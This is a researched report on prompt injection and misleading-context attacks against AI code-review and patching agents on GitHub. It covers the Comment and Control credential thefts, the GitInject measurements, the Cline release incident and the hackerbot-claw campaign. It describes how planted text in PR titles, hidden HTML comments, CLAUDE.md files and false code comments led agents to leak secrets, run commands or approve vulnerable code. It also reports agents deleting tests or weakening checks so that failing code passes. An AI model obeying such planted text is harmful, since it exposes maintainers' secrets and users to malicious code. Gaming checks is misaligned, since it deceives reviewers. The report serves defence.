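# Prompt injection through code and pull requests against AI review and patching agents

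## What AI review and patching agents do, and where outsiders' text reaches them

In projects that develop software in public, strangers can propose changes as pull requests (PRs). Other people inspect each PR, and a maintainer, someone with the right to alter the project's code, decides whether to merge it. AI agents now do part of this work. A review agent inspects a PR and recommends accepting or rejecting it. A patching agent writes code to fix a fault that a person has reported or a tool has found. Both run on large language models and read a lot of text written by people the project does not know. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that the agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. An attacker can also mislead the agent without injecting instructions, by describing a dangerous change so that it looks safe.

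### From submission to merge

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, the largest host of software projects. A pull request there consists of a diff (the lines of code it adds, changes or removes) and metadata. The metadata is the title, the description and the commit messages, which are the author's short notes on each saved step of the work.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical set-up, used by the open-source content management system strapi. When someone opens a pull request or marks it as ready for review, GitHub starts an automated job called a workflow. The job runs on a temporary virtual machine called a runner, which copies the repository to its disk and launches Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through an add-on called the Claude Code GitHub Action. The agent receives a prompt written by strapi's developers that lists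 things to check, including error handling, input validation and the logic that decides who may log in. It reads the change and posts its findings as comments on the pull request.

Microsoft's threat-intelligence team, which studied the same add-on in spring 2026, reports that after an event triggers it, the add-on fetches the text of the issue or pull request, inserts it into the prompt, connects the agent to its tools and passes everything to the model. The prompt can include the diff, title, description and earlier comments. The runner may also hold secrets such as cloud credentials and keys for publishing packages. In a laboratory test, Microsoft used injected text to make the agent reveal the key that the workflow uses to log in to Anthropic's model. Anthropic blocked that route in May 2026.

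Review agents also look beyond the diff. The agents that Alexopoulos and colleagues describe search the project's files, inspect its history and run web searches. Copilot code review explores the repository, carries observations from one review to the next and reads linked issues and pull requests, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. GitHub has also added support for MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data. Agents need this wider context because code that looks sensible in isolation may still contradict the project's requirements, but reading more sources also gives outsiders more places to leave text.

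The agent's verdict is normally advice, and a maintainer decides whether to merge. But a project can configure its automation to merge whatever the agent approves, which Alexopoulos and colleagues treat as the worst case.

A patching agent often starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the project's page. On many public projects, anyone with an account can post one. According to BTW Media's *GitHub's AI value is measured at the accepted pull request*, which summarises GitHub's documentation, Copilot can work in the background on a branch (a separate line of the code), run tests there and open a pull request. Other patching agents don't need an issue. The cyber reasoning systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA, searched for the vulnerabilities themselves.

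Microsoft found an example of an attack through an issue on a copy of a large documentation project. The copy's workflow let an AI bot search the repository, read files and create a pull request from its changes. Someone posted an issue that looked like a request for diagnostic telemetry but led the bot step by step to add hidden code to a documentation page and open a pull request with the result. If a maintainer had merged it, the page would have sent the attacker visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to find out which attacks work. The issue's author had no permission to write to the repository but did not need it, because the bot had that permission.

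### The inputs an outsider can write

| Input | How an outsider's text gets there | Which agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | The outsider opens a pull request | Review agents; patching agents that revise an existing pull request |
| Code comments | They arrive inside the diff, or sit in code that the project merged earlier | Both |
| PR metadata | The outsider fills in the title, description and commit messages | Review agents, and patching agents that work on the pull request |
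| Issues and their comments | The outsider posts them with an ordinary account | Patching agents; review agents that follow links to issues |
| Dependencies (other people's packages that the project uses) | The outsider publishes a package or contributes to one | Either, if the agent installs the package or opens its files |
| Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | A pull request changes the file, or a dependency brings one along | Both, as guidance on how to work |
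| Images | The outsider attaches a screenshot to an issue or pull request | Either, if the workflow passes images on and the model accepts them |

An agent can receive text that people don't see. Microsoft observed attackers hiding instructions in HTML comments inside issues. Browsers don't display these comments, but the agent receives the raw text, so a maintainer can read the issue carefully and still miss the instructions.

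Agent instruction files are a special case because the agent is supposed to obey them. Project documents like these can improve a review. In one test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code cited a project's own database security rules when it objected to a change. An attacker who can rewrite such a file, or add another, gets the same influence. The risk therefore depends largely on whether the workflow takes the file from the project's accepted code or from the proposed change.

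Dependencies are harder to assess because what an agent reads from them depends on what the maintainers let it do. In tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code could ask to install packages, but the researchers refused every request and also blocked code execution. Their results therefore cover the text of the pull request but not dependencies.

The same text can also reach two agents. If a patching agent writes a fix for an issue filed by an outsider and links the fix to it, a reviewer such as Copilot may read the issue as background when it judges the fix.

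### Why a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Older software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written program sends a database its query and the user's input separately, and the database never executes the input. A language model instead receives the maintainers' prompt, the diff and the stranger's description as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it computes its output from the whole sequence.

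Developers can enclose the outsider's text in markers and add a warning that everything between them is data. Vendors can train a model to give the developers' prompt priority. Both make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but neither guarantees that it won't. The markers and the warning are more tokens in the same sequence, and training shifts the model's tendencies without adding a rule that the software enforces. Microsoft recommends such a warning, but only as one of several layers, saying it makes the agent more predictable and stops simple attacks. It notes that most of these integrations already include system prompts and filters meant to separate the developers' instructions from outsiders' text.

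These agents need outsiders' text to do their work, which adds to the difficulty. A reviewer needs the author's explanation because a diff seldom shows why somebody wanted the change, and a patching agent has to act on the issue that describes its task. The telemetry request that Microsoft found looked like any other feature request, and a bot that refused all instructions from strangers would have had nothing to do. Maintainers want such a bot to follow strangers' requests up to a point, and that point is hard to specify.

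### Hijacking, misleading framing and plain error

An agent can approve or write unsafe code through three kinds of failure, which call for different remedies. In hijacking, the agent abandons its task and follows the attacker's instruction. In misleading framing, it keeps to its task but reaches a wrong verdict because of how someone described the change. In plain error, the agent misses or introduces a fault without an attacker's involvement.

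Suppose a pull request adds code to a web application that displays names typed in by visitors. Unless the program escapes the names, meaning it makes special characters harmless, a visitor can enter a script that runs in other people's browsers. The new code doesn't escape them, and a comment next to it falsely says that the program has already checked the input. If the review agent examines the code, relies on the comment and approves, the failure is misleading framing. If the comment also contains an instruction to stop reviewing and post an approval, and the agent follows it, the failure is hijacking. If an honest developer wrote the comment years ago, when it was true, and the agent relied on it, the failure is plain error, even though the comment and the wrong verdict are the same as in the first case. Error differs from misleading framing only in the author's intent, but hijacking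 can be told apart from both by the agent's behaviour.

Alexopoulos and colleagues produced almost exactly this situation in a private copy of centreon, a monitoring program. They reintroduced a known fault of the same type and submitted the change to CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent. To check whether the program escaped the fields in question, CodeRabbit searched the code for the name of the escaping function. It found the name in a comment the researchers had planted, withdrew its objection and accepted the pull request, although the comment changed no executable code and the fault was still there. The deception worked partly because the search tool did not distinguish comments from working code. The researchers call their method contextual-bias injection rather than prompt injection because it does not hijack the model's instructions.

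A filter that looks for commands addressed to the agent will miss a false comment about the code, because the comment contains no command. Removing comments and descriptions before the review takes out misleading text, but also any accurate information they contained. Neither measure helps if the agent would have missed the flaw in the code alone.

Review agents miss many problems. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 real pull requests in which human reviewers had marked problems. Given only the diff, the models found 15 to 31 per cent of these problems. The figures are a rough guide to how review agents perform now, because not all the problems were security faults, another language model did the scoring, and stronger models have appeared since March 2026.

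The evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers judge 296 AI-generated pull requests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes to real issues with automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents delete tests or weaken automated checks to get failing code to pass. A project that relies on passing checks can therefore accept an unsafe change even when nobody has attacked the agent.

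### What the attacker wants, and what access it takes

An attacker may want a review agent to approve unsafe code or a patching agent to write it. To get approval, the attacker needs an account, a pull request and a project whose workflow runs on outsiders' pull requests. Alexopoulos and colleagues simulated an attacker who undid old security fixes, so the flaw, and sometimes a working exploit, was already public. A public project's workflow files are also visible, so an attacker can read which prompt and tools the reviewer uses and rehearse against a private copy. To get a patching agent to write unsafe code, an attacker sometimes needs only permission to post an issue.

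Maintainers can restrict who starts a workflow. For its laboratory tests, Microsoft enabled access for people without write permission, a setting that a project might choose so that newcomers' contributions also get a review. In projects where people, automated tests and code scanners also check the code, the agent's approval alone does not put it into the product. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a deceived agent in such projects as one weakened check among several. They did not test their pull requests on human reviewers, but they expect that reviewers would have been suspicious.

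Human reviewers have been deceived too. In the "hypocrite commits" affair of 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately vulnerable patches to the Linux kernel as ordinary contributions, and some got through parts of the review. In the case of the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, a trusted maintainer had passed off malicious code as routine upkeep. Both cases resemble misleading framing. Unlike human review, AI review lets an attacker rehearse the deception in private, as often as necessary, against a copy of the reviewer.

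### How common AI review is, and why projects adopt it

Alexopoulos and colleagues quote an estimate by PullFlow, a maker of code-review tools, that AI review played a part in 1 of every 7 pull requests in late 2025. GitHub reported that by March 2026 Copilot alone accounted for more than one in five code reviews on its platform, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. These two shares cannot be compared to measure growth, because PullFlow counted pull requests and GitHub counted reviews. Use of AI-assisted code review rose by more than 90 per cent in a year, according to GitHub's annual report of October 2026, as summarised in Japanese by @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*.

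Much of the demand for these agents comes from the volume of code that needs reviewing. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports, from the same GitHub data, that agents started over 40 per cent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which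 a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

The share of changes the company merged and the share it later reversed both stayed roughly flat. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is little evidence about security, because the company would not reverse a change over a vulnerability it hadn't noticed. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Its code was in private repositories, where strangers cannot open pull requests.

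Public projects may also have few people available to review code. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025, all in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity. Usually a single developer reviewed the change and no one else on the project saw it, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026).

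## Comment and Control: pull-request text that took over three vendors' agents

The security researcher Aonan Guan showed in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) that text in pull requests and issues could take over AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. He found the weakness in Anthropic's agent in 2025, confirmed it on the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, and published the case in April 2026. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers usually use to direct machines they have broken into. Comment and Control needs no such server, because the attacker leaves instructions on GitHub, the agent carries them out, and the results come back there as a comment or a commit.

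### What the planted text did in each agent

Claude Code Security Review, a GitHub Action from Anthropic that inspects pull requests for vulnerabilities, inserted the pull request's title into the agent's prompt unfiltered and set no limit on the agent's tools. Guan opened a pull request with an instruction in the title to run a command on the runner. The agent ran it and included the output in its report, which the workflow posted on the pull request as a security finding. The first command only showed which user account the agent was running under. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that when Guan disclosed this in October 2025, Anthropic asked whether the method could also reach access tokens or its API key, and Guan showed that it could.

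Google's Gemini CLI Action does routine work on issues, and its prompt included the issue's title, body and comments. The researchers planted instructions in the title and comments and disguised some of the text as a trusted section of the prompt. The agent ignored its safety instructions and posted its Gemini API key in a public comment.

GitHub Copilot Agent is a patching agent that starts work when someone assigns it an issue. The researchers hid instructions in an HTML comment in the issue's body, leaving only a short request for debugging visible. Once someone had assigned the issue, Copilot followed the hidden instructions and opened a pull request with a file that contained four credentials. The runtime protections GitHub had added against such leaks did not prevent this one.

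These demonstrations show that the attacks could work, but they give no success rate. The attack on Anthropic's agent also depends on which trigger the project chooses for its workflow. Outsiders usually submit pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and GitHub by default withholds the project's secrets from workflows that these pull requests start. Guan notes that some projects choose a trigger that gives these workflows access to the secrets. The attacks on Gemini and Copilot went through issues, which GitHub's default does not cover.

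### Why one pattern worked on all three

All three agents took strangers' text into their prompts, could run commands and publish to GitHub, and ran on machines that also held secrets. Guan regards this combination as the underlying weakness. The vendors had added different filters and warnings, but the attack succeeded even against Copilot, which had the most layers of defense. Guan compares the attack to phishing, which works because employees, like these agents, have to read messages from outside.

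Elad Meged of Novee Security, who builds AI agents for automated penetration testing, blames the harness, the software around the model that turns its output into commands, file reads and network requests. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he describes prompt injection as only the means of delivery. A harness may approve a command because it looks harmless, then publish the output by default. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they can put a secret on a public page. If Meged is right, training a model to refuse more planted instructions makes the attack rarer but doesn't fix the harness. Guan's proposed remedy, giving an agent only the tools and secrets its task requires, would help whether the fault lies in the model or the harness.

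### What an attacker gains besides credentials

For code safety, the attacker's control over the agent matters more than the theft it allowed. In the Anthropic case, the stolen data appeared inside the security review, so the attacker controlled part of the review's content. An attacker could also try to make the agent omit a real finding or declare a dangerous change safe. If that worked, even a maintainer who makes the final decision would start from a false report.

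A patching agent gives the attacker a way to write, as in the telemetry issue that Microsoft found. Whoever wrote the Copilot issue chose the contents of a file that Copilot committed and proposed for merging. The file held credentials in the demonstration, but an attacker could use the same method to request program code. A stolen access token can extend the damage beyond that pull request if the project has given the token write permission.

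### How the vendors responded

Anthropic first rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, then raised the rating to 9.4. It paid Guan $100, while Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. GitHub had at first closed the report, saying it could not reproduce the problem, which it called a known issue without significant risk. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built the protections to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026, but described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict.

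Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the one tool he had used. Lyons reports that it also changed its documentation to advise projects to use the action only on trusted pull requests and to require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors. Following this advice would prevent the automatic attack, but projects would lose automatic review of strangers' code, which may be the code they most want a security reviewer to check. The maintainer would also have to notice the planted text, which may be hidden.

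Google added warnings to the Gemini agent's system prompt, but Guan objected that the agent still had the same tools, according to an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. He also said that the attack on Anthropic's action would work in principle with different text, though he had not tried to fully bypass the fix.

None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory, according to Lyons and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Such notices matter because projects can pin a workflow to one version of an action and keep running that version after the vendor has released a fix. Guan told Lyons he knew of users on a vulnerable version who might never learn of the problem. The vendors did not answer her questions.

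GitHub had published a security roadmap for Actions in March. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that it includes narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections. The firewall alone would not stop Comment and Control, because the attack's results leave through GitHub itself.

Later findings support Guan's doubts about piecemeal fixes. In July 2026 Help Net Security reported Meged's tests on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the vendors' default configurations. Anthropic patched each leak he reported and paid him for it, but each time he found another way to get the secrets. He considers the individual patches sound but thinks that paying per finding encourages a vendor to treat one structural problem as a series of separate, resolved ones.

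Google handled Meged's finding differently from Guan's. It published an advisory with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and called the change an "Update to the Trust Model". Meged prefers that description because it identifies the fault as structural. Google's harness had failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured. The weakness in OpenAI's Codex arose in multi-stage workflows, where a later stage trusted what an earlier one had left in the shared workspace.

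### Exposed workflows at large companies

In December 2025, four months before Guan published, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described the same weakness in workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells tools that scan for such faults and promotes them in the article. The company also released free detection rules and claims to have been first to identify and disclose the pattern, although Guan had reported his attack privately to Anthropic in October.

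Aikido found affected workflows at five or more Fortune 500 companies. Daelman does not say how many workflows or companies Aikido examined, so the rate is unknown. He adds that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable, and that some attacks required a collaborator's permissions while others needed only an issue or pull request from a stranger.

His most fully documented case is Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted incoming issues. The workflow stored each issue's title and body in environment variables before placing them in the prompt. This precaution keeps a stranger's text from running directly as a shell command, but the model still reads it. In Aikido's test, planted instructions led the agent to write credentials into the public body of the issue. Aikido used a private copy of the repository and test credentials. Google fixed the workflow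 within four days of the report.

The Claude Code and Codex actions ignore users without write permission unless maintainers change the default. Daelman found that changing it for Claude Code almost always let an attacker obtain a privileged GitHub token, even when the agent fetched the attacker's text with its own tools instead of receiving it in the workflow's prompt. Codex became vulnerable only if maintainers also weakened another safety setting.

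### GitInject: testing the attacks on real workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compared models systematically and measured whether an attack works better from one place than another, which neither Guan nor Aikido did. The framework creates a temporary repository on GitHub, installs a workflow, submits the attack and lets GitHub run the job. It then inspects the repository to see, for instance, whether a credential has appeared in a comment. For attacks meant to make a review miss a fault, a language model judged the review, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

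They ran eleven attacks on five workflows. Two of these used Claude Code, one to review pull requests and one to sort issues. The other three used Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, a coding agent that ran on OpenAI's models in these tests. Because some attacks did not apply to every workflow, there were 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 succeeded against at least one model:

| Attacker's goal | Successful combinations |
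|---|---|
| Make the review leave out a security fault | 5 of 6 |
| Obtain a credential | 5 of 10 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 4 of 4 |

The researchers ran each combination five times with each model they chose for it, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same outcome. The attack meant to run up the workflow owner's bill used a very long pull-request description. A single pull request cost the owner of the Claude workflow $1.11, and $0.32 even when the agent refused to comply.

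Isbarov and colleagues studied only workflows that start on a stranger's contribution without a maintainer's approval. They left the vendors' published GitHub configurations unchanged, except for giving the Gemini workflow a trigger that makes secrets available to pull requests from forks, an option Google documents with a security warning. A search of GitHub in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention the Claude Code action, 2,200 that mention Codex and 1,600 that mention Gemini CLI. These counts measure how common the tools are but not how many projects let strangers start them. Claude Code and Codex prevent that by default.

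The researchers compared their live results on GitHub with three existing benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. The attack succeeded on GitHub in 14 of 69 test cases. AgentDojo, the most accurate simulator on these attacks, classified 10 of the 14 as failures, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. The simulators lacked details of the real runner, such as the credentials that GitHub's standard set-up step leaves on its disk.

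Live runs also showed that an attack suggested by a language model was a false alarm. In the attack, a pull request would make a repair agent move a release label to unreviewed code. It worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when the pull request came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for.

### Instruction files succeeded where descriptions failed

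The location of the planted text usually mattered more than its wording. These workflows took agent instruction files (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI) from the proposed change, and the tools loaded them before the agent read the pull request. A stranger who opened a pull request could therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing it. The table shows how many attacks succeeded by each route, excluding attacks on the bill.

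| Model | Through pull-request or issue text | Through an agent instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

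In 14 comparisons across the seven models that obeyed a planted instruction file, Isbarov and colleagues put the same instruction in the file and in the description. It worked only in the file in ten comparisons and in both places in the other four. In a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten paraphrases of each of two attacks all succeeded in the instruction file and all failed in the description.

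One of these attacks is directly relevant to unsafe approvals. The pull request added a module meant to stop other websites from submitting forms in a logged-in user's name. The module's check of secret tokens can take slightly longer when more of a guess is correct, which may help an attacker work out the token. The same pull request included an instruction file for the reviewer, with the claim that a separate security team handled such comparisons. Claude flagged the fault without the file, but with it, Claude reported that the token handling was appropriate and raised only points unrelated to security.

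The attack needed no stolen credential and no command on the runner. It falls between hijacking and misleading framing because the agent obeyed a planted instruction but kept reviewing. The agent's report looked normal, so a maintainer who saw only the report would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, unlike older models from the same companies. Both attacks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers could not tell whether training, capability or the vendors' system prompts explained the difference. They also calculated that an attack that failed in all five runs could still succeed in up to 43 per cent of attempts.

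Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab, another host for software projects, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, using workflows they wrote themselves. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on both platforms when placed in the instruction file. When placed in the description, they failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, one attack obtained a token in all five runs and the other corrupted the review in one run. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives descriptions the same authority as instruction files, but they did not test this.

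### Which configurations stopped the attacks

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request. They also gave the protected agents five ordinary review tasks to measure how much the defences reduced the agents' usefulness.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Keep GitHub's token off the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
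| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Those three and the author restriction | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Limiting automatic review to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because each came from someone outside the trusted list. It would not help against a malicious instruction file that the project had already merged. Removing the agent's permission to merge keeps a wrong verdict from automatically putting code into the project, but the verdict is still wrong, so all nine attacks count as successes in that row.

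Removing Markdown files worked against attacks through instruction files because the agent never saw the files, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes. The protection may not last, because vendors decide which files their tools load as guidance, and the list is growing. For example, Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from another type of file, which the researchers did not test as an attack route.

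The combination they recommend for projects that accept outside contributions did not stop two attacks: the long description that runs up the bill, and a pull-request description that causes the reviewer to overlook a fault. Tool restrictions can block a command that would expose a credential, but they can't prevent the second attack because the reviewer can omit a finding without issuing a command.

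## Attacks on live open-source projects in 2026

In January and February 2026, attackers planted instructions for AI agents in the issues and pull requests of live open-source projects. The targets gave detailed accounts of two cases: the theft of a publishing credential from the makers of the coding agent Cline, and a campaign by a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Cline's agent very probably followed the planted instructions. The agents that hackerbot-claw tried to steer refused, but the account did serious damage by exploiting ordinary workflow faults.

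### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, according to the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). The workflow placed the issue's title directly in the prompt. Its few GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not push code.

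An attacker could get around that limit through GitHub's cache, which stores files so that workflows need not download them again. Cline's issue workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published a new version every night. Anyone who controlled the issue workflow could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the legitimate files, then add altered files for the nightly workflow to load. The nightly workflow held the keys for publishing Cline, and Adnan Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that these keys could also publish the regular releases.

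Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness privately on 1 January. In his own copy of the repository, he had written an issue title telling the agent that it needed to install a package before continuing. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, complied in every test. The package's installation script ran immediately, before the model could inspect it. Khan wrote to Cline three more times without a substantive answer, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

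Someone else had already tried the method on the real project. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Michael Bargury (2026) describes searching GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovering a deleted issue from 28 January. The issue's title also told the agent to install a package. The account that posted it, whose name resembled "github-actions", closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Khan's test repository had been public, and Bargury thinks the attacker copied the method from there. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed in a way that Khan recognised as a trace of cache tampering, possibly done with a tool he had released himself.

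On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan forwarded the claim, and Cline replied that it had replaced all of them, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

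The security company StepSecurity estimated that users downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. StepSecurity detected the release within 14 minutes, according to HackerNoobTips, a secondary source. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors, which Khan had worried about most because they update automatically for a much larger group of users.

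According to The Hacker News (2026), a researcher at the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Bargury objected to Cline's own low rating and considered the breach as severe as possible. These assessments differ because they consider actual and potential harm respectively. People who installed version 2.3.0 got unwanted but harmless software, but whoever held the token could have sent them malware.

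The link between the issue and the release is partly inferred. Cline confirms that its workflow was vulnerable, that the token was exposed and that an outsider used it. It explains how an attacker could have gone through the agent but does not say that this one did. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in but says the actual entry point is unclear. Bargury attributes the issue and the release to the same person with high confidence, and the sequence of events fits his explanation well. However, none of the three accounts includes a log of what Claude did after reading the issue, and Bargury could not recover the script that the package was meant to fetch. The accounts therefore do not prove that the agent followed the instructions in the issue.

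### hackerbot-claw: ordinary faults did most of the damage

The hackerbot-claw account appeared on GitHub on 20 February 2026. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) accepts that description in *hackerbot-claw*, while Pillar Security lists the model only as "claimed". Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection for GitHub workflows and advertises it throughout his article.

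The monitoring company Datadog was one of the targets. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, its engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper counted 16 pull requests and two issues that the account opened across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. The table uses their report for Datadog's repositories and Sharma's for the others.

| Target | Weakness the account tried to use | Result |
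|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of software | The workflow ran code from the pull request with the project's own permissions | Code ran, and the attacker stole a token with write access |
| akri, a cloud-computing project | Any commenter could make the workflow run a script from a pull request | Code ran |
| Trivy, a vulnerability scanner | The workflow ran code from the pull request with access to secrets | The attacker took over the repository |
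| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The workflow inserted a branch name into a shell command | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The workflow inserted file names into a shell command | Code ran, and the attacker pushed a harmless commit |
| RustPython, a version of Python | The workflow inserted a branch name into a shell command | The command started but failed |
| ambient-code/platform | An AI reviewer loaded its instruction file from the pull request | The agent refused twice |
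| Datadog's datadog-agent | An AI agent that sorts issues read the attacker's text | The agent refused twice |

In the first six cases, the workflows ran an outsider's code or inserted an outsider's text into a command, so the attacker did not have to deceive an AI agent. Both faults predate AI review. Sharma's article gives conflicting totals, from four to six, for the number of projects in which code ran. His evidence for the Microsoft project is indirect, because it rests on a step that lasted more than two and a half minutes when it should have taken milliseconds. He rated the attack on Datadog's scanner as only likely to have succeeded, but Datadog later confirmed it.

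Trivy suffered the most damage. A workflow ran the attacker's code on 28 February, and 19 minutes later the attacker used a stolen token to push a commit directly to the repository. According to Sharma's summary of the disclosure by Aqua Security, Trivy's maker, the attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's code-editor extension. Pillar Security reports that the extension gave instructions to AI assistants already on developers' machines. Sharma does not say how many people installed the extension. Aqua said that people who had installed Trivy through package managers or container images should not be affected.

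Datadog detected the attack on its scanner with its own AI reviewer, which classifies incoming changes as benign or malicious. The alert arrived 33 seconds after the first pull request opened, but the workflow did not wait for the review and had run the attacker's command 16 seconds earlier. That command failed, but a second pull request succeeded 18 minutes later. Branch and tag protections kept the attacker from altering the main code or its releases.

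Khan alerted other researchers to the wider campaign, and Sharma published his analysis on 1 March. A security advisory on Openwall (2026), dated the same day, warned maintainers that the exploitation was ongoing.

### The AI agents that refused

In the attack on ambient-code/platform, the pull request replaced the 109 lines of guidance in the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions for Claude, the reviewer, to alter the project's README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The workflow loaded this file from the pull request, let any GitHub user start a review and gave the job write access to the repository. It logged a warning about allowing an outside user but continued to run.

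The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not follow the planted instructions and opened its report with a warning about them. A second pull request disguised similar instructions as the project's review guidelines. Claude again advised against merging. That review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence in the campaign that held, but his account shows a second one in the same workflow. A list of permitted tools stopped the agent from writing files or using Git, so it could not have changed the README even if it had been deceived. The list did allow comments on pull requests, so only the model's refusal prevented a false approval.

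At Datadog, the attacker posted two issues for an agent that assigns incoming issues to teams. The attacker used one to instruct the agent to label every open issue, and the other to instruct it to add an entry to the file that determines who must approve changes. The text addressed defensive instructions in Datadog's prompt, so the attacker knew at least some of them. Claude identified both attempts and continued with its normal task. Datadog says even a hijacked agent could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

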